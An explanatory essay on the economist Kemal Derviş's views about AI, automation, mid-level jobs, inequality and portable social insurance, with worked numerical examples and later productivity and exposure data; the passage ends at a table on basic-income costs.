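# Kemal Derviş on artificial intelligence, automation and jobs

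## Derviş's career and his writing on technology and work

Kemal Derviş (1949–2023) was a Turkish economist who served as his country's economy minister, headed the United Nations Development Programme and then ran a research program at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. While at Brookings, he wrote a regular column for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. Several of his columns between 2015 and 2019 discussed how digital technology, including artificial intelligence, would affect work. He thought technology was destroying mid-skill jobs faster than comparable ones appeared, and that governments had to rebuild social insurance around workers who change jobs often.

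Derviş approached AI as a problem of distribution and social insurance, much as he had earlier approached trade, financial crises and climate change. He asked who would get the extra income if the machines arrived, who would bear the risk of losing a job, and what the state would owe the people bearing that risk. His work is useful on these questions but not for predicting what machines will be able to do, since he was not a technologist.

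### Career

Derviş finished his doctorate at Princeton in 1973 with a thesis on substitution and employment in a planning model of the Turkish economy. He went on to teach there and did early work on general equilibrium models for development policy. These models describe a whole economy as a set of equations in which every market must balance at once, so a change in one industry affects wages and prices in the others. This is good training for thinking about automation, where the losses of the workers a machine replaces are only the first of many effects. Decades later, Derviş recruited the economist Dany Bahar to Brookings, and Bahar recalls him still writing production functions on a board. The recollection appears in *In memory of Kemal Derviş, 1949-2023*, a set of essays by colleagues that Brookings published in October 2023.

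He joined the World Bank in 1978 and stayed for 22 years, finishing as vice president for poverty reduction and economic management. In 2001, in the middle of Turkey's worst modern economic crisis, Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit made him economy minister. He became well known for the recovery program he pushed through. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, put him in charge of the UNDP in 2005. From April 2009 to November 2017 he directed the Global Economy and Development program at Brookings.

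In 2010 Derviş joined an international advisory group on social protection under Michelle Bachelet, the former and future president of Chile. This appointment may explain more about his columns than his better-known posts do. The group's 2011 report recommended basic minimum income guarantees and universal access to affordable services such as health and education. In the Brookings essays, Homi Kharas describes this work and calls Derviş a long-standing advocate of social protection who feared that policymaking without inclusion would fall hostage to authoritarianism and populism. Derviş therefore already believed in social insurance, for mostly political reasons, before technology gave him a further argument for it.

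At Brookings he also started a research project on technology, productivity and inequality, and asked Zia Qureshi, a former World Bank director, to work on it with him. According to Qureshi, Derviş was drawn to the puzzle of why productivity growth had slowed in the major economies while new technologies boomed.

### The writing in date order

Project Syndicate lists 122 commentaries under his name, on subjects as far apart as climate policy and the war in Ukraine. These are the ones that bear on technology and work, together with the longer pieces he wrote with colleagues:

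- 9 June 2015: in *A New Birth for Social Democracy* Derviş describes how "intelligent" machines and platforms such as Uber put workers under pressure, and proposes a lifelong personal budget of public support. He reworked it for a French economic forum as *Towards a New Social Contract for Sustainable Employment in the New Age*, adding that middle-skill jobs were becoming scarcer in developing countries too.
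- September 2015: in *Is Uber a threat to democracy?*, which The Jordan Times reprinted on the 3rd of that month, he sets the efficiency gains from ride-hailing against the losses of taxi drivers, and worries that democracies have too little time to settle the compensation.
- 12 January 2016: *Humanizing an Inhuman Future* is his response to *Humans Need Not Apply*, a book on AI and work by the American entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan. It is the only one of the columns mainly about AI and work.
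- Autumn 2016: Derviş and Qureshi (2016), in *Probing the Productivity Paradox*, connect weak productivity growth with rising inequality.
- October 2016: with Laurence Chandy, a Brookings colleague, he asks *Are technology and globalization destined to drive up inequality?* Their answer is that the effects are neither inevitable nor entirely predictable.
- 21 March 2017: *Getting basic income right* is about whether regular cash payments to everyone would suit workers whose jobs keep changing.
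- 11 January 2018: Derviş and Qureshi (2018), in *The danger in today's good economic news*, warn that a recovery in growth could hide a widening gap between incomes.
- 6 March 2018: in *Have we dodged the secular-stagnation bullet?* Derviş asks whether new technology will lift productivity enough to end a long period of slow growth.
- June 2019: Caroline Conroy and Derviş (2019), in *How to renew the social contract*, argue for benefits that belong to the worker instead of being tied to a job.

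The book *Productive Equity* came out of the Brookings project. A bookseller dates the hardback to 30 August 2018, and the report edition dates from 2019. Its main finding, according to Qureshi's summary for Brookings, is that slow productivity growth and rising inequality have common causes, mainly the way technology and policy interact. Derviş wrote less of the book than its cover suggests. He wrote the overview with Qureshi, the foreword with Joel Bell of the Chumir Foundation, the project's Canadian partner, and one chapter alone, on international cooperation. Qureshi wrote the chapters on inequality and the policy agenda, while Bahar and Karim Foda wrote those on firms and productivity. The passage closest to the columns is in the foreword, where Bell and Derviş (2019) write that automation cuts middle-income jobs by taking over the repetitive tasks common in them.

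Derviş returns to AI in *Europe's 2 peace missions* (2021), but does not mention jobs. He groups it with quantum computing and biotechnology as "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. He compares the risks with those of nuclear weapons and climate change, and wants Europe to help design treaties to contain them.

### Limits of the record

Most of this writing is about digital technology in general. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the columns of June 2015, March 2017, January 2018 or June 2019. In March 2018 it is the last item in a list of innovations that the economist Robert Gordon thought less fruitful than electricity and piped water. Even in *Humanizing an Inhuman Future* the term appears only in the first paragraph, once as part of Kaplan's subtitle, and the examples that follow are high-speed trading, Uber and Amazon. These involve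 software setting prices and companies growing until nobody can compete with them. Derviş did not address whether his conclusions about them also apply to a system that can draft a contract or write a program.

The columns are also short and cite few sources. In January 2016 Derviş wrote that the disruption could affect about 20% of GDP and 40% of jobs by 2030, without giving a source for either number. The essay with Chandy includes references and is much more cautious. Nine months after that column, he and Chandy reported that estimates of the share of jobs at risk in rich countries ranged from 9% to 47%, and called the number of new jobs equally uncertain. The foreword to *Productive Equity* disclaims any attempt to predict the future. Anyone quoting the January 2016 figures as Derviş's forecast should probably quote these later texts too.

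Several of the pieces have two authors, and there is no way to tell who wrote which sentence. In January 2018, Derviş and Qureshi called themselves "cautious techno-optimists." But Derviş repeated part of this view under his own name two months later. He believed the new technologies would raise productivity, and admitted that so far they had not.

Derviş's last listed column, on the war in Ukraine, is dated 24 August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. Sebastian Strauss, a former collaborator, based his contribution to the memorial essays on his last substantive discussions with Derviş, and describes the views in it as largely Derviş's own. The piece presents AI as a possible danger to human survival, hard to contain because it is cheap to copy and has so many uses. This account is second-hand, and it covers catastrophe and political reform but not employment. Qureshi's essay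 in the same collection connects recent AI with the older work on inequality, but gives Qureshi's own opinion.

### How a technology changes work

Arguments about automation easily go wrong because one machine can remove work, create work and change pay at once. A small hypothetical example shows each effect separately.

A job's *exposure* to a technology is the share of its tasks that the technology could do or change. If a bank's tellers spend 60% of their time taking in, counting and paying out cash, and the bank buys machines that can do this, the teller's job has an exposure of 60%. This does not mean that 60% of tellers will lose their jobs, because the machines might cost more than they save, or customers might refuse to use them.

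If the machines work well, they take over the cash handling that had filled 60% of the eight tellers' time, equivalent to 4.8 tellers, and the bank lets four tellers go. This loss of work to machines is *displacement*. The four who stay do the remaining work with a little time to spare. People also have to service the machines and watch for new kinds of fraud. These are *new tasks*, work that did not exist before the technology arrived and for which employers hire people.

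The branch is now cheaper to run. If the bank responds by opening a second branch with the same staffing, it will employ eight tellers and four advisers, or twelve people instead of the original ten. If customers switch to phone banking instead, it may close both branches. The machine is the same in both cases, but the number of jobs depends on what happens to demand, which nobody can tell from the exposure figure.

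Derviş understood that a technology could produce either a net gain or a net loss of jobs. In the Uber column, he judged that the company created more jobs than it destroyed, but that computers that could replace call-center workers were causing large net losses.

Technology can also affect relative pay. In the version with two branches, the bank needs twice as many advisers as before and the same number of tellers. If advisers take years to train, the bank has to bid for them, and their pay rises relative to the tellers'. The extra pay that more skilled or educated workers earn is called the *skill premium*. Derviş and Chandy write that modern technology substitutes for many of the tasks of unskilled workers and complements skilled workers, making skilled labor more valuable. Inequality can therefore rise even when total employment rises, so Derviş would not have judged the effect on workers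 by the number of jobs alone.

The teller is also a fair example of what he meant by a *mid-level job*, though his term for it changed. He wrote "middle-skill" in 2015 and "mid-level" in 2016, and the foreword with Bell uses "middle-income". Skill and pay usually go together, but not always, so a test of his claim could give different results depending on which it measures.

The growth columns use two measures of productivity. *Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. If the original branch served 2,000 customers a week with ten people working 40 hours each, it used 400 hours of work and served five customers an hour. With six people, it serves the same 2,000 in 240 hours, or a little over eight an hour, so labor productivity has risen by 67%.

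That figure flatters the technology, because it leaves out the cost of the machines. *Total factor productivity* is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and economists use it as a measure of technical progress. A common way to calculate it starts from a production function of the kind Bahar saw on the board:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital (buildings and machines), L is hours of labor, and A is total factor productivity. The exponents, 0.3 and 0.7, are conventional round values for the weights of capital and labor. If the machines double the branch's capital while its hours fall to 60% of their old level, the combined input falls to about 86% of its old level (2^0.3 × 0.6^0.7). Output has not changed, so A must have risen by about 16%. The rest of the 67% rise in output per hour came from giving each remaining worker more equipment.

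In his March 2018 column, Derviş wrote that the outlook for growth depended on whether new technologies would raise both measures. American productivity growth, he argued, would have to rise from 0.5–1% a year to 1.5–2% before anyone could say the danger of stagnation had passed. Output per hour takes about 70 years to double at 1% annual growth and about 35 years at 2%.

These numbers are somewhat hard to reconcile with the rest of what he believed. In the branch, the same change displaced workers and sharply raised output per hour. If machines had been displacing workers on a large scale across whole economies, productivity should have been growing fast, but Bell and Derviş report that its growth in advanced economies slowed from just over 2% a year in 1990–2004 to about 1% in 2004–2016. Part of their explanation is that the gains stayed with a few companies. Productivity at the most productive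 firms grew by around 3% a year between 2001 and 2013, against about 0.5% at all the others. Some firms could therefore have displaced many workers with little effect on average productivity. It would also mean that most workers outside those firms had not yet encountered the technology he was worried about.

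## Why he expected mid-level jobs to disappear faster than they were replaced

Derviş begins his explanation for the loss of mid-level jobs with a small group of dominant firms. In the January 2016 column, which Brookings also published, he asks why Uber, Amazon and high-speed traders were earning large profits that ordinary competition should have eroded. His answer leads him to argue that the way such firms set prices affects jobs and incomes and, through them, causes a shortage of demand in the whole economy. He supports the part about pricing with a mechanism and an example, but gives the part about jobs a single sentence.

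### Dominant firms and the jobs they replace

Under this pricing strategy, a company borrows heavily, takes on large fixed costs and deliberately sells below cost. Rivals that have to cover their costs cannot match its prices, so the company grows almost without competition until it has a near-monopoly. Then it raises prices. Derviş takes the example of Amazon from Kaplan. Amazon grew large enough to keep stock in many places before anyone had ordered it. This cut its transport costs and let it offer fast, free delivery that smaller sellers could not match.

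The warehouses explain why rivals stay away once prices go up. They give the firm a lasting cost advantage, whereas a firm that has only outspent its competitors attracts new ones as soon as it tries to recover its losses. Derviş's argument is stronger for retail than for ride-hailing, because he names no equivalent advantage for Uber and a new app can sign up the same drivers.

He also thought these firms could charge each customer a different price and so capture the whole *consumer surplus*, the difference between what people would have paid and what they do pay. Suppose a ride costs $10 to provide, and three people would pay at most $30, $22 and $12 for it. If the company has to set one price, its best choice is $22. Two people ride, the company makes a $24 profit, and the first rider keeps a surplus of $8. If software lets it charge each person their maximum, all three ride, profit rises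 to $34 and the surplus disappears. At a September 2016 Brookings event, *Reflections on Progress*, Derviş said that some customers get a service they could not afford before, but the owner of the code takes the surplus, though he admitted he was simplifying.

Derviş explains much less about how these firms affect workers. He writes that their rise removes mid-level jobs that depend on old skills faster than comparable jobs can appear. He names no occupation, gives no rate for the losses or the gains, and does not say why monopoly should matter. Software that lets one dispatcher do the work of five would remove four jobs in a competitive industry too. Market power could lead to job losses in two ways, though he spells out neither. Below-cost prices draw customers to the new firm sooner than full prices would, so the old firms shed workers sooner. And when the new firm has won the market and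 raises its prices, people buy less, which eliminates some of the jobs that the low prices had created.

Derviş's claim depends on the word "comparable." He thought Uber, his favorite example, had created more jobs than it destroyed, but in his 2015 text for the French forum he described the new platform work as mostly low-paid services that people perform within loose networks, without a regular employer. If a city loses 100 steady jobs at taxi companies and gains 150 part-time driving jobs through an app, it has more jobs but fewer that are comparable to those it lost. Employment totals alone therefore cannot refute his claim, and a fair test would also need data on pay and security.

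### Concentrated income and weak demand

Derviş next says that the super-firms contribute to extreme inequality, and that a few households gain political influence along with their wealth. He offers no evidence for this in the column, but in *The Great Income Divide* he had attributed part of the concentration of income to winner-take-all global markets, which raise the incomes of top professionals and "superstars". At the 2016 event he said that roughly 90% of the gains since the American financial crisis had gone to the top 1%, though he noted that figures varied.

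If income concentrates too quickly, he continues, firms will want to invest less than the economy saves. He explained why in a 2012 column for Project Syndicate, *The Inequality Trap*. The very rich save much of their income, and their demand for luxuries is unlikely to make up the difference, so a rise in their share of income pushes planned saving above investment. Other people had developed most of this argument, and Derviş drew on books by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Joseph Stiglitz and on a mathematical model by Michael Kumhof and Romain Ranciere.

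In the 2016 column he adds, in parentheses, that the changes in top incomes matter and not their level. A small example can test this. Take an economy with a total income of 100 a year, where the richest households receive 20 and save 40% of it, while everyone else receives 80 and saves 5%:

Saving = 0.40 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 12

If firms want to invest 12, their spending exactly replaces what households hold back, and the economy balances. Now move 5 from the low savers to the high savers:

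Saving = 0.40 × 25 + 0.05 × 75 = 13.75

Firms still want to invest 12, so output worth 1.75 has no buyer. This gap is the 5 of income that moved to the rich, multiplied by the 0.35 difference between the two saving rates. If the rich had always received 25, interest rates would have had time to fall until firms wanted to invest 13.75. Derviş is right in the sense that the shortfall comes from the rise in the rich's income from 20 to 25.

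But he is right only if the adjustment happens. If interest rates cannot fall further, firms respond to unsold output by producing less. In the simplest Keynesian model, income then shrinks until saving equals investment again. The economy now saves 13.75% of its income, so income has to fall to about 87 (12 ÷ 0.1375). It stays there as long as the rich receive a quarter of the total, even though their share has stopped changing. Taxes, benefits and public borrowing make real slumps far milder. But the level of top incomes matters when interest rates are stuck near zero, which was the case Derviş worried about in 2012.

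Debt can hide the gap for a while. If the rich lend the missing 1.75 to everyone else and the borrowers spend it, demand recovers, but debts grow every year. Rajan described the United States before 2008 in roughly this way, and Derviş used his account to explain how a country famous for saving too little could have excess saving at the top. The Princeton economist Atif Mian still defends the connection, arguing in *The Debt-Inequality Cycle* (2026) that excess saving by the wealthy weakens demand and is driving a global debt crisis. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, extra saving by the rich helps growth where businesses want to invest more than savings allow, as in much of American history, but can hurt it where weak demand holds investment back.

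This condition is hard to reconcile with the first step in Derviş's argument. Companies that borrow heavily to build warehouses use up savings, so they should ease the imbalance while they expand. The shortage of demand should come later, once the winners have stopped building and started collecting profits. Derviş does not discuss the timing.

### The forecast for 2030

Derviş thought the effects were still small in the advanced countries in 2016, but that they "could affect some 20% of GDP and 40% of jobs by 2030." "Could" gives no probability, and a job can be affected without being eliminated, so the 40% is closer to a measure of exposure than of job losses.

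The two percentages also seem odd together. If the affected 40% of jobs produce the affected 20% of GDP, those workers produce half the national average per person. That sounds more like cleaners and shop assistants than people in mid-level jobs. The percentages may refer to different things, but it is impossible to tell without a source.

The best-known estimate at the time came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. According to Goldin's *Technology and the Future of Work* (2020), they estimated that 47% of American employment was in jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Goldin also cites estimates of 9% from Melanie Arntz and co-authors, published later in 2016, and 38% from the accounting firm PwC.

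Most of the gap between 47% and 9% comes from what the researchers counted. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts whether some whole occupations could be automated, then trained a statistical classifier on the answers to rate the rest. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, this often labeled an entire occupation high-risk once enough of its tasks looked automatable. Arntz and co-authors instead used survey answers about what individual workers do. In a group of 100 bookkeepers, for example, 30 might only process invoices while 70 also advise clients and train staff. Rating the occupation may count all 100 as at risk, while rating each person's tasks may count only 30.

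Recent estimates concern generative AI, which produces text and images. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that the ILO considered one job in four worldwide exposed to it, but thought most of these jobs would change rather than disappear. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary of the study, puts the share at 34% in rich countries and 11% in poor ones. Only 3.3% of workers worldwide were in the most exposed category, according to Párraga Pérez's *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (2025). The 34% is not far below Derviş's 40%, but he was thinking mainly of platforms and pricing software, so the similarity is weak evidence of foresight.

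Another estimate comes from OpenAI, which sells the systems in question. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) combines exposure with judgments about whether the work still needs a person and whether lower prices would bring in enough new customers to keep people employed. By this measure, 18% of American jobs face a relatively high short-term risk of automation, 24% may see employment fall as the work is reorganized, 12% could grow, and 46% should change less. The first two groups total 42%, again close to Derviş's number. The judgments about human necessity and demand are rough because an OpenAI model made them, and Richmond says the categories are not forecasts of job losses.

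### The workers he had in mind

Derviş's main statistic about the people under pressure, from the 2015 text, is that real pay for American men with only a high school diploma fell by 21% between 1979 and 2013, or about 0.7% a year. He gives no source. He blames the changing nature of work and the splitting of production into separate stages and places. Uber and recent AI cannot be the main cause, because the decline began in 1979. In much of Europe, where wages were better protected, he saw the same pressure in higher unemployment.

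He thought older workers would have particular trouble, since adapting meant changing jobs, moving house or learning new skills. One reason is probably that they have fewer working years in which to recover the cost of retraining. A course that costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises later earnings by $6,000 a year, takes ten years to pay for itself, which may suit someone of 30 but not someone of 58. At the 2016 event Derviş spoke of people who had earned their living in one way for 30 or 40 years and had no easy alternative.

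People who moved from steady employment into app-based work still had work, but no longer had an employer to share the risk of illness or a bad month. Derviş put the number of active Uber drivers in the United States in 2015 at 162,000, and mentioned Handy, a startup that connected households with independent contractors for domestic jobs. The people he expected to flourish had either learned valuable, flexible skills early in life or inherited money.

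Newer research suggests a different list of exposed workers. In the ILO brief, Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so lower-paid jobs tend to look more exposed. A later measure, based on asking ChatGPT what it could do, has a correlation of +0.42, so higher-paid jobs tend to look more exposed. Anthropic's 2026 study of actual AI use found that the most exposed workers were disproportionately female, older and highly educated, according to Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* Computer programmers and customer service representatives ranked as the most exposed to displacement. Men with a high school diploma and a manual job are mostly absent from these findings. Derviş's idea of the vulnerable mid-level job has held up better, because *The OECD AI exposure measure* places current AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work.

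### Why speed worried him

In *Despite war and economic crisis there is hope for human progress*, a column from the turn of 2015–16, Derviş suggests that an "unprecedented speed of change" may lie behind many of the world's problems, because it causes disruptions faster than governments can manage them. His examples are regulators who fell behind financial innovation before the 2008 crisis and terrorist networks that took up encryption. He wanted institutions to catch up with the technology, and said at the 2016 event that he did not want to stop it.

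The same reasoning applies to jobs. A simple example assumes that all the jobs in his 40% figure disappear, which goes further than he did. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, one worker in 40 retires each year. If the losses were spread over 40 years, employers could in principle avoid layoffs by not replacing people who retire, although young people would have to look for work elsewhere. If the same losses came in the 14 years from 2016 to 2030, only about 14 of every 40 affected workers would retire in time. The other 26 would need new work in mid-career, when retraining is expensive and many have families and mortgages.

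His evidence that the change was so fast is poor. In the January 2016 column he reports that more than 90% of all data in history up to 2013 had accumulated in the previous two years, but data can accumulate without changing anyone's job. Productivity is a better measure, and he was using it by 2018.

### Optimism about productivity, with a test

In the March 2018 column, Derviş replied to two pessimists, Robert Gordon, who had a low opinion of digital inventions, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Summers thought the United States suffered from "secular stagnation", a chronic tendency to save more than businesses wanted to invest. He believed only a negative interest rate could have balanced saving and investment.

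Derviş replied that the slow technical progress Gordon described could be causing the stagnation Summers described. Slow progress lowers the return on new investment, so firms invest little even when borrowing is nearly free. If technology does raise productivity, returns rise and firms invest more, which lifts the interest rate that balances saving and investment back above zero. In the example above, stagnation would end if better technology made firms want to invest 13.75 instead of 12.

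The argument holds only if workers do not receive all the gains as higher wages, since investors would otherwise earn nothing extra. Derviş says nobody expects workers to receive all of them. But while higher profits encourage investment, they also go largely to people who save a lot. Technology would end stagnation only if it raised investment by more than it raised saving, and he does not show that it would.

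Derviş wrote that expectations had changed by 2018, but he was careful about the evidence. American productivity growth had reached an annual rate of 2% in the middle two quarters of 2017, but was negative in the first quarter and zero in the last. In January, Derviş and Qureshi had already described the boom as led by consumer demand and said it was too early to choose between optimists and pessimists. These doubts explain the "cautious" in "cautious techno-optimists" and the test Derviş set in March, that annual growth should reach 1.5–2%.

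The official figures for American businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), are as follows:

| Year | Growth in output per hour | Growth in real hourly pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | −4.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | −0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

Output per hour grew by an average of about 1.5% a year over the five years, and by about 2.4% over the last three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%, Used Car News reported. Growth was also 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The rate for that quarter alone was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly rates vary too much for one to be conclusive.

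U.S. labor productivity growth has passed Derviş's test, though the test was not very demanding. On current data, growth averaged 1.5% a year even between 2007 and 2019, the period that had caused so much pessimism, and the 2.2% average from late 2019 to the end of 2025 only equals the average since 1947. Growth has returned to normal, with no sign yet of the unprecedented transformation he described in 2016. The figures also do not identify the cause, since output per hour also reflects investment, management and how fully firms use their capacity. Derviş wanted total factor productivity to improve as well, which these figures do not measure.

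He and Qureshi expected inequality to rise whether or not growth recovered, because they thought new technology would keep raising the skill premium, move income toward the leading firms, and create global near-monopolies. These changes all affect how income is divided, so faster growth would not reverse them. If output grows by 2% and the leading firms' owners receive the whole gain, the gap between them and everyone else widens faster than it would with 0.5% growth.

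American data since then fit the general worry. Compounded, the figures in the table show that output per hour rose about 8% from 2020 to 2025, while real hourly pay and benefits barely changed. The inflation of 2022 accounts for much of that gap. But workers' share of business output also fell, to 53.8% at the end of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures are averages over all workers, so they cannot show whether people in mid-level jobs did worse than highly skilled workers.

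The skill premium, the extra pay for education, is the least secure of the three reasons. It might shrink if AI takes over well-paid analytical work, as the newer exposure measures suggest it could. The leading firms would then save on their most expensive staff, and their owners would keep the savings unless rivals with the same software forced them to cut prices.

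## His proposals for benefits, retraining and competition policy

Derviş's proposals start from an imbalance between employers and workers. In many countries, sick pay, pensions and training come partly through an employer, so someone who changes jobs or starts driving for an app can lose them. In a 2017 Project Syndicate column, he wrote that demanding flexible labor markets without continuous safety nets meant advocating "a lopsided world in which employers have all the flexibility." He wanted *portable benefits*, which belong to the worker and continue after a job ends, rather than limits on changing jobs.

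Center-left parties had traditionally relied on collective bargaining to insure people against such losses. Derviş thought this was getting harder as companies split production into pieces. He wanted the state to organize the insurance instead, though he still wanted unions to defend their members.

### Citizen accounts

In June 2015 Derviş, then a vice president of Brookings, proposed a "citizen account", a lifelong personal budget of public support. One part, the "family account", would pay for parental leave, child care and time off to look after sick or elderly relatives. The state, employers and individuals would contribute in amounts that depended on income. Another part, the "learning account", would support education throughout life, including time spent teaching skills to others.

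His model was Norwegian parental leave, in which public policy sets the terms for exchanging pay for time and families decide whether to do so. Parents could take 49 weeks on full pay or 58 weeks on 80% of pay, and could save part of the leave until their children started school. The longer option is worth 46.4 weeks' pay (58 × 0.8), so a family that chooses it gives up 2.6 weeks' pay for nine more weeks at home.

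Conservatives had also proposed individual accounts, in which people save for their own retirement, borrow for their own studies and buy their own health insurance. If everyone saved 3% of their pay for ten years, someone earning $25,000 would have $7,500 and someone earning $100,000 would have $30,000, ignoring interest, although the lower earner probably needs retraining more. Under Derviş's plan, the public sector would be mainly responsible for funding the accounts, so it could pay more into the lower earner's.

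Even with public money, individual accounts can leave some workers unable to pay for retraining. Suppose 100 workers have $5,000 each, and ten of them lose their occupations and need retraining that costs $30,000 each. The accounts hold $500,000, enough for the $300,000 bill, but each of the ten is $25,000 short while the other 90 have money they do not need. Ordinary insurance pools the money and pays it to the workers who lose their occupations. Derviş wanted insurance in his system, but he also wanted individual budgets "instead of generalized social protection", and he never said how much money would stay in a common pool. This may be the most important gap in the proposal for workers who lose their jobs to technology.

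### What France did with the idea

In the longer version of the 2015 column, Derviş noted that France's prime minister, Manuel Valls, had announced "individual activity accounts" that January. A year later, Derviş described similar plans from France Stratégie, which advises the French government, and the American entrepreneur Nick Hanauer. People would earn "claims" by living legally in the country, and could earn more by gaining qualifications, doing community service or earning money. They could exchange these claims for retraining, family leave or extra retirement income. The French version he praised in 2017 used points, with preset "prices" for each benefit and a limit on how much a person could withdraw at a time. He thought only the most extreme libertarian would hand out the money with no guidance.

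In a June 2019 column, which the World Economic Forum reprinted as *The 2 major challenges that democratic governments face in the digital age*, Conroy and Derviş cited a training account that already existed in France. They wanted to extend the model to unemployment insurance, personal leave and pensions, as the French think tank Terra Nova had suggested. They also asked for privacy safeguards and some protection against imprudent choices.

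France's training account, the *compte personnel de formation*, credited workers with hours of training until a 2018 law converted the hours into euros. France compétences, the public body that provides most of the money, reports in *Le compte personnel de formation* (2026) that people who work at least half time usually receive €500 a year, up to €5,000 in total. Unskilled and disabled workers receive €800 a year, up to €8,000. Workers keep their balance whenever they change jobs, and since November 2019 they have been able to buy courses directly through an app.

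People have used it heavily. *Les chiffres-clés* (2025), published by Caisse des Dépôts, the state institution that runs the app, counts 9.9 million courses worth €14.61 billion by the end of 2025, and 40.9 million people with money in their accounts. The average private-sector balance was €2,414. Demand peaked at 2.1 million courses in 2021 and had fallen to 1.39 million by 2024.

It is much less clear whether the courses helped people's careers. In *La régulation du compte personnel de formation (CPF)*, written for the French Senate, Capus (2026) found that the account reached the people it was meant for. Of its users, 79% were not managers and 58% had no education beyond the secondary-school diploma. But only 17.4% of the courses in 2025 led to a qualification on the national register of occupational certificates. Driving licenses accounted for 17% to 30%. A license can help someone get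 to work, but many of the people who bought one gave personal reasons. Only 57% of those who enrolled completed their course successfully, and most of the others dropped out.

Capus also cites a 2023 labor ministry study in which 35% of job seekers were working eight or nine months after their course. Some of them would have found work anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the training. Fraud cost somewhere between €43 million and €250 million a year. Some account holders took kickbacks for enrolling in fake courses, and criminals used stolen identities to spend other people's balances.

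The government has since restricted the account. In May 2024 it introduced a €100 charge for users with jobs, except those whose employer helps to pay. It raised the charge to €150 in 2026, according to the trade union confederation CGT's *CPF : 150 € pour se former, le gouvernement fait payer la crise* (2026). It also limited how much of their balance people can spend on certain courses, and stopped most people with jobs from using the account for a car license unless someone else contributes. Capus estimates that the measures save about €950 million in a full year and recommends keeping them, although the charge seems to have slightly reduced use by non-managerial workers. La Grande Conversation's *AvenirPro, le souffle court d'une réforme ambitieuse* (2026) expresses more concern about the restrictions and describes the reform's effect as real but incomplete.

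Derviş had hoped that employers would add their own credits for retraining, but they supplied only 0.8% of the funding in 2024. Just over 2% of firms with ten or more employees had made a voluntary payment in the previous three years. These payments worked fairly well, since workers spent 71% of the money, often on a course they had already chosen.

The French experience supports Derviş on both portability and the need for guidance. The 2018 law abolished the lists of eligible courses, and the government has been reintroducing limits since 2024. The amounts are also small for the problem he had in mind. A worker who loses an occupation after three years has €1,500, and even the €5,000 ceiling will rarely pay for a complete change of career.

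### The job mortgage

In the January 2016 Brookings column, Derviş described the "job mortgage", a loan for longer training proposed by Jerry Kaplan, the entrepreneur whose book had prompted the column. A company that expects to need certain skills sponsors someone willing to learn them, and the trainee borrows against future wages. Repayments begin with the job and cannot exceed a set share of income. If no job appears, the trainee repays only part of the loan and the company covers the rest.

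Derviş gives no figures, so the following ones are purely illustrative. A warehouse clerk borrows $30,000 to train as a nurse, with a hospital as sponsor and a repayment cap of 10% of income:

- If the hospital hires her at $50,000 a year, she repays $5,000 a year and clears the debt in six years, ignoring interest.
- If no job appears and her share of the debt is 40%, she owes $12,000 and the hospital pays $18,000. On a salary of $30,000 elsewhere, she repays $3,000 a year for four years.

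If one trainee in five ends up without a job, the hospital loses an average of $3,600 per trainee (0.2 × $18,000), so it has a reason to forecast its needs carefully. In *Humans Need Not Apply*, a public discussion of his book at the Carnegie Council, Kaplan (2016) complained that student loans paid for almost any subject, whether or not employers wanted it, and that borrowers could not escape the debt even through bankruptcy. He thought lenders with their own money at stake would finance nurses before lawyers.

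The same caution would disadvantage older workers, whom Derviş particularly worried about. A nurse who starts at 61 and retires at 65 repays only $20,000 of the $30,000, so lenders would prefer someone younger. Derviş also does not say what happens if the promised job disappears after two years, which is likely when technology changes quickly. The cap would keep a nurse's payments affordable, but she would still owe $20,000 for skills that employers might no longer want.

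According to The Economist's review of *Humans Need Not Apply*, Kaplan's sponsors would get a tax break for agreeing to hire. Derviş leaves out of his summary this tax break, which would make companies more willing to take part but would move some of their risk to taxpayers.

Derviş credited the job mortgage to Kaplan, who traced the principle back to Milton Friedman and others. But the World Economic Forum republished the column as *Could 'job mortgages' help us adapt to the digital age?* (2016), and two years later Mahroum, in *AI raises lots of questions*, attributed the idea to Derviş without mentioning Kaplan. The Forum's headline was also misleading about Derviş's priorities. He thought that job mortgages would be useful, as would legal reforms to bring partly self-employed people into social insurance, but he considered both far too small for the change he expected.

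### From a universal to a guaranteed basic income

A *universal basic income* is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident. In 2017 Derviş liked that it would put a floor under everyone's income, let people choose how to spend the money, and follow them between jobs. He objected mainly to the cost. A payment of $2,000 a year would do little except relieve the most extreme poverty, while $10,000 would make a real difference but could cost 10–15% of GDP, depending on who qualified. By 2019 he and Conroy called payments to everyone "simply unaffordable", because $1,000 a month would cost as much as the whole US federal budget.

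Both claims can be checked against official figures. The Census table *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years* gives 329.5 million US residents in July 2020, of whom 256.7 million were adults. Federal spending was $4.108 trillion in fiscal 2018 and $4.447 trillion in fiscal 2019, according to the U.S. Treasury (2019). CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2019) puts the fiscal 2019 deficit at $984 billion, or 4.6% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $21.4 trillion.

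| Who receives it | $10,000 a year, as a share of GDP | $1,000 a month, as a share of 2018 federal spending | $1,000 a month, as a share of 2019 federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 12% | 75% | 69% |
| All residents | 15% | 96% | 89% |

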